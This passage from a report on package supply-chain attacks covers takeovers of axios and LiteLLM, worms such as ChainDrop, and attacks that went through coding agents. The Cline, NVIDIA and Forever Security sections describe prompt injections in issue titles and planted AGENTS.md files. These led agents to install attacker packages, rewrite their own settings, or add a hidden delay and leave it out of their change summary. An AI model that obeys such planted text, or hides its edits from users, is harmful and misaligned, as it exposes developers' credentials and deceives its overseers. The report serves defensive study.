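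Ye and colleagues then tested models that search a collection of documentation before writing code. They added misleading pages that promoted substitutes for popular packages. The attack succeeded more than half the time for some libraries, including the plotting tools matplotlib and seaborn, and could work even when only 0.01% of the collection was misleading. The tests covered Python, Rust and JavaScript and used models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now well behind the leading ones. The researchers assumed that users would install whatever the model suggested without checking it.

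*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied the standing instructions that many coding agents load at the start of a task. These files, often called skills or rules, describe a team's conventions and preferred libraries, and developers share them. The researchers altered harmless skills to favour a chosen package while keeping each skill's apparent purpose. They then gave models ordinary programming tasks and counted how often the package appeared in import statements, install commands or manifests.

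The altered skills made the chosen package appear much more often in the output of several open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Skill-checking tools had difficulty detecting the changes. But Liu and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, so their results do not show how often a complete agent would install the package. The results also do not show whether the strongest commercial models are as easy to steer.

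A misleading skill could do more damage than a misleading document, because the agent loads the skill for every task and treats it as guidance from the developer. A misleading skill also makes invented package names more useful to an attacker, who no longer has to wait for a model to produce one by chance.

### How people and agents make the same mistakes

| Mistake | How a person makes it | How an agent makes it |
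|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name | Mistypes it or copies it from a tutorial | Usually copies it from the project's files |
| Module or command name used as a package name | Guesses that the names match | Repeats a confusion from its training text |
| Invented name | Follows a model's suggestion | Generates the name and may install it at once |
| Public package in place of a private one | Runs the usual install command | Runs the same command |
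| Untrusted registry | Follows altered setup instructions | Follows the same instructions, often without a pause |
| Promoted package | Trusts a recommendation | Follows a skill or retrieved documentation |

A model's errors are easier for an attacker to predict than people's typing errors, which are scattered over many possible misspellings. An attacker has to guess which misspellings will be common, but anyone with access to the same model can ask it the same questions and see which wrong names recur. If thousands of developers use that model, they may all receive the same wrong name.

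An agent also reads much more text than a person would before an install, and acts on more of it. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, an error message recommended a package controlled by the attacker. A person might search for the name before installing it, but an agent working without supervision could install it as the next step in fixing the error.

With dependency confusion, it makes little difference whether a person or an agent runs the command. Both can type the correct name and still get the stranger's package, because the package manager selects the package afterwards. To prevent this, someone has to configure the package manager never to look for private names in a public registry.

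## What happens when a genuine package is taken over?

In a package takeover, an attacker uses stolen or misused publishing rights to publish a malicious version of a genuine package. An agent can then install malware even when it requests the right package from the right registry. Careful spelling and a well-configured package manager don't help, because the name and source are both correct. The package also has what a cautious developer would look for, such as a long history, many users and known maintainers.

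### Stolen publishing rights

In such an attack, often called a "registry compromise", the registry itself usually works as designed. It accepts a new version from anyone who presents valid credentials for the package, and it has no way to detect whether they are stolen. Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*, a summary of one series of attacks in 2026, found no evidence that anyone had breached the npm or PyPI registries. The attackers used stolen credentials to publish all the malicious versions.

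An attacker who controls a maintainer's registry account, a publishing token or a release pipeline can publish new versions of a package. A maintainer uses the account to log in and publish by hand. A publishing token is a secret string that lets a program publish without anyone logging in. Many projects have a release pipeline, an automated process that builds each new version from the source code and sends it to the registry.

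Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, which attackers then have to get people to install. PyPI's *Incident Report* contrasts this with takeovers, which put malware into packages that are already widely used. It describes attackers either looking for projects with weak logins, repositories or release processes, or stealing tokens from developers who install the latest versions of other packages. Many of those developers maintain packages of their own, so one takeover can supply the credentials for the next.

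### axios, 31 March 2026

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. About 174,000 other npm packages depend on it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions.

The attacker had spent about two weeks deceiving that maintainer. Solar Designer (2026) quotes the maintainer's post-mortem at length in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list. Someone posing as a company's founder invited the maintainer to a workspace on the messaging service Slack. The workspace had the company's branding, channels with plausible posts, and probably fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. In a video meeting that followed, apparently with several people present, the maintainer saw a message that something on their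 computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the missing item, thinking it belonged to the meeting software, but it was malware that gave the attacker remote access to the computer and to the npm credentials.

The maintainer's account had two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. At first the maintainer could not explain the break-in and suspected that the attacker had used a recovery code. The post-mortem gives a simpler explanation, that the attacker controlled the computer the maintainer used to log in. A second factor makes a stolen password less useful, but it offers little protection in that situation.

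The attacker published version 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and version 0.30.4 about 40 minutes later, so that users of both the current and the older series could receive the malware. Datadog Security Labs compared 1.14.1 with the previous version and found the same source code. The only meaningful change was a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which no axios code used. The attacker had put this package on npm the day before, under a name resembling the genuine package crypto-js. The install script in plain-crypto-js downloaded and started remote-access malware for macOS, Windows or Linux.

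When a developer or agent installed axios, npm also fetched plain-crypto-js as one of its dependencies, so nobody had to be fooled into typing the lookalike name.

npm also listed 1.14.1 as the latest version, so anyone who installed axios without specifying a version during those hours received it. Coding agents often install packages this way, as the tests by Sharma and colleagues showed, and after a takeover the habit leads them straight to the malicious release.

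Once running, the malware sent the attacker a list of the files in the user's main folders. It could then run any commands or programs the attacker sent. Datadog Security Labs found serious faults in two of its three forms. On Windows, the remote-control part did not start on the first run. However, the malware arranged to download itself again at each login, so the attacker could have supplied a working copy later. On Linux, it sent the list of files and then crashed if it was running in a container or on a build server. Many coding agents work in these environments, so their users avoided the worst of the attack because of the attacker's mistake.

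The attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete the first public warnings. Another axios maintainer tried to help but had fewer rights on the project than the stolen account, so they could not lock the attacker out or prevent their repairs from being undone. That maintainer contacted npm directly, and npm removed the two versions at 03:15 UTC according to the post-mortem, or about 03:40 according to Datadog. The first version had been available for roughly three hours.

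### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

A week earlier, attackers had taken over LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, without deceiving any of its maintainers. They did this through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their own software. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's build process installed the newest version of Trivy each time it ran. When the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, the build process installed it.

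The scanner ran in an environment that contained a token for publishing on PyPI, which it didn't need. The attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that they bypassed the project's usual release process and that its source code on GitHub remained clean. Someone who read the public source code before installing the package would not have found the malicious code.

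PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them. (LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI did not receive its first report until 79 minutes after the upload.) Lanyado's empty package with an invented name received about 30,000 downloads in three months. A takeover reaches people much faster because the package already has users.

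Downloads can outnumber victims, because one company's build servers may download the same version many times and some copies may never have run. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations.

Many of the people affected may not have known they used LiteLLM. The company warns in its notice that other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, could have brought it in as an indirect dependency.

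The malware searched for much the same secrets as the npm attacks described earlier, along with database passwords and command histories. The official advisory, reproduced in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), says it also tried to retrieve secrets from Amazon's cloud service for storing them. It installed a background service that contacted the attackers for instructions. If it was running in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, it also started a new container there. Removing the package would therefore not have ended the attackers' access.

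As with axios, the attackers tried to suppress warnings. The company FutureSearch first reported the malware to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how someone using the owner's account closed the public report on GitHub, while hundreds of automated accounts filled the discussion with spam. The attackers could not reach PyPI's reporting function, and 13 users sent warnings through it. An agent or developer who checks a project's GitHub page for signs of trouble may be reading a page that the attacker controls.

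The attack was part of a larger campaign in which attackers also published malicious versions of the Python package telnyx after the Trivy compromise. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators later linked the March attack on LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP, and that Australian police have charged two men alleged to be members. Datadog Security Labs considers the axios attack unrelated because its methods differed from those used in the campaign.

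### When did the LiteLLM malware run?

Published accounts disagree about when the malicious code ran. PyPI's report describes malware that "ran on install". According to the advisory, the code ran when a program imported any module from the package. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a report from the project's GitHub page, according to which the code ran every time Python started.

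The disagreement comes mostly from treating two versions as one. According to LiteLLM, version 1.82.7 had the malware only in an ordinary module, part of the software's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 had it there too, but also contained a malicious .pth startup file. Willison (2026) likewise reports in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malware in 1.82.7 took effect only on import, while 1.82.8 needed no import. The advisory's description fits 1.82.7, although its list of references includes the startup file from 1.82.8.

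Neither version relied on an install script. PyPI's phrase is reasonable shorthand for 1.82.8, because installing that version was enough to cause an infection the next time Python started. pip is itself a Python program, so even a second, unrelated install could have triggered the malware. The phrase is wrong for 1.82.7, because someone who installed that version but never loaded the affected code would not have been infected.

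If a coding agent installed 1.82.8 and then ran the project's tests, any Python test would have started the malware. With 1.82.7, the malware would have started only if the tests loaded the affected part of LiteLLM.

### LiteLLM again, 21 October 2026

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release pipeline after the March attack. They also replaced their long-lived PyPI token with PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives the pipeline a short-lived token. On 21 October 2026, another attacker used that pipeline to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

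*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May, when someone at the company published a configuration file containing the master key to a system that ran coding agents. The developers quickly noticed and removed the file. They put the key on a list of keys to revoke but never revoked it, and the attacker used it on 10 October.

The agents in that system needed only to propose changes to code on GitHub. The company had given the system a token belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation, without limiting what it could do. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the task called for a small permission, but anyone who got into the system gained authority over every company repository. GitHub did not ask for a second factor either, because the token came from a login that had already passed that check.

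With this access, the attacker stole similar tokens from two engineers. A LiteLLM release normally needed the approval of a special account tied to a device in the company's office. That week, the developers had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, and any two engineers could start and approve a release, so the two stolen tokens were enough. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway.

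The malicious version stayed on PyPI for just under two hours. Martin reports that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads, and that Microsoft found the malware ran whenever Python started, as 1.82.8 had done in March. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. Wiz recognised this as a known kind of fraud, in which criminals run AI models on a stolen account and the owner is billed. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October.

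In March, the attackers bypassed the release process, so the package on PyPI visibly differed from the source code on GitHub. LiteLLM acknowledged that in October the project's own pipeline built, signed and published the malware.

### From Shai-Hulud to ChainDrop

In the axios and LiteLLM attacks, people chose the target and published the malicious versions themselves. Shai-Hulud automates this work. It is a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it uses stolen publishing credentials to move from one package to another.

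IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes the pattern from cases handled by the security company Sygnia. Attackers gain control of one maintainer's account or release process and publish a malicious version of a popular package. An install script runs the malware on the computers of people who install it. The malware searches each computer for credentials, and if it finds any that allow publishing, it adds itself to the packages they can publish. Those packages' users then install it too. In *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, Trent (2026) points out that the attacker has nothing more to do after the first step.

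Suppose the agent with three permissions is working on the laptop of someone who maintains six npm packages and has a publishing token saved there. The agent installs a charting package, and one of its dependencies contains the worm. Minutes later, the worm has used the token to publish new versions of all six packages to npm. The agent had no permission to publish, and its log shows one successful install.

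The first campaign appeared in September 2025. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported another in November 2025 and a similar worm in February 2026, according to the related articles listed with *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). A variant called Mini Shai-Hulud followed. Halting Problems dates the variant's first malicious releases to 20 April 2026, in packages for developers who work with the business software company SAP.

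On 11 May 2026, the security company Aikido discovered malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages from the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, according to a LiteLLM notice to its users. One of the PyPI packages was the official Python package of the French AI company Mistral. Its malware ran on import, so the campaign did not depend entirely on install scripts.

The largest wave with a well-documented count began on 4 August 2026. Attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a JavaScript package for storing data, and used it to publish a malicious release. The release spread a worm that researchers called ChainDrop. Elastic Security Labs (2026) found that the worm used stolen npm credentials to alter every other package the maintainer could publish. Muncaster reports that it also reached packages associated with companies such as the food-delivery service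 Deliveroo and the software company Qlik.

Counts of the affected packages differ:

| Source | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| StepSecurity, 4 August, 18:10 UTC | 444 | Packages |
| StepSecurity, same time | 2,212 | Versions |
| *Infosecurity Magazine*, 5 August | Over 430 | Packages |
| Sweden's CERT-SE, 5 August | Over 400 | Packages |
| Singapore's CSA, 6 August | Over 1,300 | Versions |

The first two counts come from *ChainDrop npm Worm*, which Likhith (2026) wrote for the security company StepSecurity while the number was still rising. CERT-SE's *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026) is a warning from Sweden's national computer security incident team, and CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) is from Singapore's cybersecurity agency. The worm often published several malicious versions of one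 package, which explains most of the apparent disagreement. The two counts of versions still differ, and the later one is lower. "Over 400 packages" is the safest figure, and Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, uses it too. StepSecurity found that the worm reached that many packages in under four hours.

News reports also mention two billion monthly installs. That number measures how popular the packages normally are, and only a small part of a month's installs could have happened while the malicious versions were available. Still, it shows how easily an agent could come across one of these packages. For example, flat-cache and file-entry-cache each have over 500 million downloads a month. Both are small utilities that an agent would probably install as indirect dependencies rather than request by name.

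Smaller incidents followed. In late August, the worm's method turned up in a tool that generates code for web applications. Aikido's *Popular code generator for TanStack Query hit by supply chain worm* describes malware that spreads to every package its victim maintains. In September, Aikido found an older Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases, Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. On 8 October, a variant appeared in the npm package tensorlake, according to Cross (2026) in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*.

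These campaigns share a method and often some code, but that does not prove that one group is behind them all. Researchers also disagree about which campaigns belong to the same malware family. Walton's *ChainDrop* (2026) calls that campaign the latest wave of Mini Shai-Hulud, while Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) describes it only as similar to Shai-Hulud. Woollacott's article refers to a 111-day gap before the September releases, but ChainDrop appeared during that gap, so the count evidently covers only one version of the malware.

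### Why the worm is hard to remove

A company that publishes packages often uses them in its own software. IntelFusions reports that some of Sygnia's clients had published infected packages and also installed them internally. When such a company rebuilds a computer from scratch and reinstalls its usual software, it can infect the computer again. Deleting the malicious package is not enough, so Sygnia advises rebuilding the whole release process from trusted sources.

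Even replacing stolen credentials, the usual first response, can cause damage if the malware is still running. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026), a warning published the day after ChainDrop appeared, advises leaving the stolen token alone at first, because revoking it activates another part of the malware. Halting Problems describes a similar trap in Mini Shai-Hulud, which erases the computer's files after someone revokes the credentials, and notes that nobody knows how many developers lost files this way. Victims should therefore disconnect the infected computer before replacing the exposed credentials.

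An agent can make a takeover harder to manage. If it set up several environments on the same day, any of them may be running the malware, and the developer may not remember that they exist.

### The three cases compared

| Case | What the attackers stole or misused | When the code ran | What it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios, 31 March 2026 | The lead maintainer's npm and GitHub accounts | During the install | Files and remote control of the computer, though faults limited this on Windows and Linux |
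| LiteLLM, 24 March 2026 | A PyPI publishing token, exposed through the Trivy scanner | On import (1.82.7); also every time Python started (1.82.8) | Credentials, cloud secrets and Kubernetes systems, with over 119,000 downloads |
| Shai-Hulud and its successors, since September 2025 | Maintainers' npm and GitHub credentials | Mostly during the install, sometimes on import | Credentials and the victims' own packages, with over 400 packages in ChainDrop alone |

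## How have coding agents been used in package attacks?

In the axios, LiteLLM and Shai-Hulud attacks, the malware worked the same way whether a person or a coding agent ran the install command. In other cases since August 2025, attackers have used the agent itself. An attacker can get an agent to install a package that its user never wanted. Malware already on a computer can use an agent to search for passwords, for example. It can also change the agent's settings or instructions so that a later session starts the malware again.

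### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Most people use it as a code editor extension, but npm also distributes a command-line version. Anyone can open an issue on Cline's GitHub page, which is a public post that reports a bug or requests a feature. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated job that ran another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, whenever someone opened an issue. Claude Code read the issue, looked through the source code and wrote a first response.

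According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the job's GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues, so the agent could not use it to change the source code. But the agent could run commands, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) tested this setup in a copy of the repository. In every attempt, text in an issue's title got the agent to install a package that Khan controlled. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, had no chance to inspect the package's install script, because npm ran it during the install.

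The issue-sorting job ran on a temporary machine, and the only secret directly exposed there was the key for the language model. The greater danger came from a build cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs finish faster. Every night, a separate job used files from the same cache to build and publish a test version of Cline. Code running in the issue-sorting job could tamper with those files, and the nightly job would then load them while it had access to Cline's publishing tokens.

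| | Issue-sorting job | Nightly release job |
|---|---|---|
| What started it | Any GitHub user opening an issue | A schedule |
| Its purpose | To read code and answer issues | To publish test versions |
| Secrets it held | A key for the language model | Publishing tokens for npm and two extension marketplaces |
| Build cache | Shared | Shared |

An attacker with those tokens could also have published ordinary releases, sending a malicious update to millions of developers. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and npm ties it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and npm package for its test and ordinary versions. The tokens could not be used to publish Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors, which has separate credentials.

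The agent's effective authority extended to publishing Cline itself, through a cache not listed in the permissions of the job's GitHub token. Someone who checked only that token would have concluded that a hostile issue could do little more than produce misleading comments. The agent was also a confused deputy, because it used access that the issue's author lacked. Miller's wider bound, TA, would have revealed the problem, because it is based on the assumption that programs pass along anything they can.

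### From the warning to the bad release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email, and tried three more times over the next five weeks. Cline did not act on any of these messages. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

By then, someone else had probably tampered with the cache. Khan had noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. Khan's own tool for testing such caches can cause failures of this kind. On 10 February, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline, and Khan passed the information to the company.

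Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all its old publishing tokens, but someone had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked. The developers had checked npm's management page for their organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not include the exposed one. Cline now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on such a page.

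At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Its only change from the previous release was an added install script that put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* gives StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Microsoft's security researchers noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installs that day.

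Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that no user received malicious code. But the attacker who held the token could just as easily have chosen to install a program that steals credentials.

The token is presumed, but not proven, to have been stolen through the flaw Khan found. Khan's test showed that an issue could make the agent run code, but Khan did not take any credentials. Khan writes that whoever published version 2.3.0 "presumably" exploited the same flaw, and that the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in. Cline's post-mortem also presents the flaw as the cause, but it does not identify an issue or agent run that led to the theft.

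If the attacker did get in this way, the agent made the attack much easier. A maintainer sorting issues by hand would have had little reason to install a package that a stranger requested in an issue title. The agent also responded to every issue automatically, so an attacker could keep trying different wordings. Cline now describes such a setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning that any user could run commands on the machine.

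Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes a test that the security company Tenet completed in June 2026. Its researchers wrote fake bug reports with a recommended fix that involved running a harmless npm package they had published. Coding agents at more than 100 companies ran it. Some developers would probably have run the package too, since they often try fixes they find in bug reports, but someone would first have had to read each report and believe it.

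### Nx and the AI tools on its users' computers

Six months before the bad Cline release, attackers stole a publishing token from Nx, a popular system for building JavaScript projects, without misleading an agent. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own post-mortem, traces the theft to an injection flaw in one of its automated GitHub jobs, which treated text from an outsider as part of a command. BeyondMachines reports that the attackers put their text in the title of a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and that the flaw was only five days old.

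In the Nx attack, a title written by a stranger led to a stolen publishing token, as also appears to have happened at Cline. Automated jobs that handle outsiders' text were dangerous before anyone put language models in them. The Nx flaw is easier to fix, because an ordinary program can treat a title strictly as data. A language model reads its task and the title as one stretch of text, so developers cannot be sure that it will ignore instructions in the title. They have to limit what the agent can do if it follows those instructions.

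On 26 August 2025, the attackers used the token to publish malicious versions of several Nx packages. These stayed on npm for four hours according to Strumpflohner, or just over five according to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025). The packages' install script collected GitHub and npm tokens, keys for logging in to servers, and cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded them to public GitHub repositories, where others could also find them.

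The script also used AI tools already on the victim's computer. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* describes how it used the command-line versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q to search for sensitive files. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools to find and steal data.

The AI tools made the script's search more flexible, because a model can recognise a sensitive file that has an unusual name or is in an unexpected place. They gave the script little or no extra access, since it already had the developer's rights. They also made the attack somewhat less reliable, because a model may refuse a suspicious request and many victims would not have had any of the three tools.

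BeyondMachines reports that Wiz researchers found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files. Those figures cover everything the malware stole, so they don't show how much the AI tools contributed. The AI tools probably contributed little, at least for credentials, because developers' software usually saves tokens and login keys in standard locations where an ordinary program can find them.

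The attack would still have worked if humans had installed every package, because the packages were genuine and their install script ran for everyone. Some victims may not have decided to install anything. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the Nx developers discovered the next day that their editor extension had been installing the malicious versions automatically. They released a new version of the extension without that feature.

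On 28 August, after npm had removed the packages, attackers used stolen tokens to get into victims' GitHub accounts and make some of their private repositories public. Nx now requires manual approval for every release and has replaced its long-lived publishing token with npm's Trusted Publishers. LiteLLM later adopted the same kind of system on PyPI.

Attackers have also exploited agents while their owners were using them. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) describes npm packages from a fake programme for cryptocurrency start-ups. The packages installed data-stealing programs on Windows and a backdoor on macOS, and redirected AI agents' requests to services run by the attackers. These requests normally contain the developer's instructions and parts of the files the agent is working on, so the attackers could follow the project as it develops.

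### Malware that returns through settings files

Coding agents read settings and instructions from files at the start of a session. Some settings contain commands that the agent's harness runs automatically, for example to tidy the code after each edit. Many code editors and package managers have similar files. An install script that runs with the developer's rights can usually change all of these files.

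According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, a worm called Miasma added the same small program to seven settings files used by the coding tools Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, the editor VS Code, and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler. A developer could then start the malware by opening the project's folder or installing its dependencies. SafeDep links Miasma to the June 2026 attack on Red Hat's npm packages and to the wider Mini Shai-Hulud campaign.

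Suppose the agent with three permissions installs a charting package on Monday. The package's install script steals the developer's credentials and adds a command to the agent's settings. On Tuesday the developer reads a security warning, removes the package and replaces every stolen credential. The package manager deletes the files it installed, but it keeps no record of what the script changed elsewhere, so the added command remains. When the developer starts the agent on Wednesday, the command runs the malware again, and it steals the new credentials.

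If the changed settings file is in the project's folder, the developer may upload it to the shared repository without noticing. Colleagues who download the project could then start the malware even if they never install the package. A careful reviewer could catch this because the file would appear in the diff. But many agents also keep settings in the user's home folder, outside any project, so changes to those never appear in a diff.

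Malware can also first arrive through a settings file. Google Cloud describes a malicious file for the Cursor editor in a folder named "coding-challenge". An editor reads this type of file when someone opens the folder, and this one led to attacker-controlled code from the internet. Someone submitted the file on 19 March to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, all of which missed it for several days. An analyst at Google's security company Mandiant later confirmed that it was malicious. A check on package installs would not have caught this attack, because it did not involve a package.

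Malware can also influence an agent through written instructions. Many projects have an AGENTS.md file, which contains instructions for coding agents on how to build and test the software. daily.dev summarises a demonstration by NVIDIA in which a malicious library wrote its own AGENTS.md for Codex. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to programs written in Go and to leave this out of the summary of changes.

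OpenAI concluded that the attack was not much riskier than any other compromised dependency. This is reasonable as far as the library's access is concerned, since its code could have added the delay itself. But the instruction file stays in the project after the developer removes the library, and a later session may follow it. The delay would also appear among edits the developer had asked for, where it could look like the agent's own mistake. NVIDIA recommends protecting AGENTS.md files against tampering and watching for unexpected changes to other files.

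Long before coding agents existed, malware could survive the removal of a package, for example by installing a background service. The LiteLLM malware did this in March 2026, and Cross reports that the worm in tensorlake did too. An agent's settings give malware another place to hide that developers may not think to check. Anyone cleaning an infected computer therefore has to inspect the settings of every agent, editor and package manager on it, as well as its background services. Wiping the computer and reinstalling its software is safer, as long as the developer does not copy the old settings back or download an infected project again.

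### The instruction file aimed at Codex

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) reports a real attempt to use a coding agent both to install malware and to let it return. An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions to install function-color, a malicious npm package. The company's software blocked a coding agent's attempt to install the package on that computer.

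The file therefore got the agent to try to install the package, but the attack failed because the software blocked the install before any of the package's code ran. This is a single case, and nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer.

It is also unclear how much harm the package would have done there. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that function-color belonged to a campaign that delivered malware to Windows computers. But the file's instructions relied on a part of macOS to start the install, so the package may not have suited the computers the file was written for.

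Forever Security then tested the file on Codex. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex obeys such a file only in trusted folders, which include Downloads if the user has already worked there. The researchers report that when they started Codex in Downloads, it altered its settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts, whatever task they gave it. Most of the tests used a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

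The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command. That command could have reinstalled function-color the day after a user removed it. npm has since replaced the package with a harmless placeholder, so the command no longer installs malware. Deleting only the AGENTS.md file leaves the altered settings in place.

The researchers also wrote their own file for Claude Code, with instructions to change a setting so that it would send its requests, including the user's login token, to a server they controlled. Claude Code did this in about half the tests, and the researchers found it much harder to fool than Codex. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the agents were instructed to do different things.

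Forever Security believes a website could have put the original file on the customer's computer, because web pages can save files to Downloads without a click. It built a page that does this, and *BleepingComputer* tried it in several browsers, according to David. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, although they showed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval first. These results don't establish that an attacker used this method.

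This kind of attack also depends on people starting an agent in their Downloads folder. Forever Security reports that about half its customers do this, but elsewhere in the report it says only that half the companies it measured had employees using these assistants. The company sells software that monitors agents, and David could not check its figures independently.

This attack depended on the agent more than the others described here. A text file in Downloads does nothing until someone opens it, and operating systems do not treat it as a program that needs approval. Codex installed the package while working on an unrelated task. A person might have read the file, but would have had little reason to install a package unrelated to their work.

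The attacker's choice of package also helped the customer. Other researchers had already documented function-color, so Forever Security's software could recognise it as malware. If the same instructions had named a newly published package, they could have passed any check that relies on a list of known malware.

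## Can the agent, or a check before the install, recognise a bad package?

To stop a malicious package that nobody has reported yet, the agent, a person or a separate program has to judge it before any of its code runs. In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested how well coding agents do this without being told to be careful.

### Twelve ordinary-looking projects

They built twelve scenarios around small Python projects with working source code. Each scenario contained a trap, usually in a file that an agent normally reads during setup.

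| Class | Scenarios | What the project contained |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 6 | Misspelled or altered package names, including one file with 377 of them |
| Source | 3 | Instructions or a dependency file that added an untrusted registry |
| Version | 1 | A genuine package fixed at a version with a publicly known security flaw |
| Settings | 1 | A build file that made pip use altered settings |
| Program output | 1 | An error message that recommended an unrelated package |

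One of the source scenarios came in two forms, with the untrusted registry either on the same computer or on an external website.

The researchers tested nine pairings of a harness and a model. They ran Claude Code with three Claude models, GitHub's Copilot CLI with two of the same models, OpenAI's Codex CLI with three OpenAI models, and Cursor's agent with its automatic choice of model. They always made the same ordinary request, which was to set up a newly downloaded project, install its dependencies and check that it worked. They ran each pairing ten times on most scenarios. For the version scenario and four of the name scenarios, they ran it three times on each of ten packages.

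An agent passed only if it avoided or flagged the problem before the install. A warning afterwards counted as a failure, because the package's install-time code could already have run. The timing matters less for a version with a known flaw, which does no harm until someone exploits it, so a late warning still gives the developer time to update. Claude Opus 4.8 warned after the install in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code, but Bagmar and Saraf counted these runs as failures too, because the agent had installed the flawed version.

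### Good with names, poor with sources

Every pairing caught obvious misspellings in 29 or 30 of 30 runs. Names that differed from the real one mainly in a hyphen or dot, as "acmebilling" would from "acme-billing", were harder to catch. Cursor caught these in only 2 of 30 runs, while Opus 4.8 caught them in all 30 runs in both of its harnesses. Large numbers of misspellings did not reliably make agents suspicious. Three pairings always caught the file with 377 misspellings, and three never did.

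Most pairings did much worse with untrusted sources:

| Harness and model | Altered hyphen (of 30) | Dependency confusion (of 10) | Registry on same computer (of 10) | External registry (of 10) | Registry hidden in dependency file (of 10) | Altered pip settings (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
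| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

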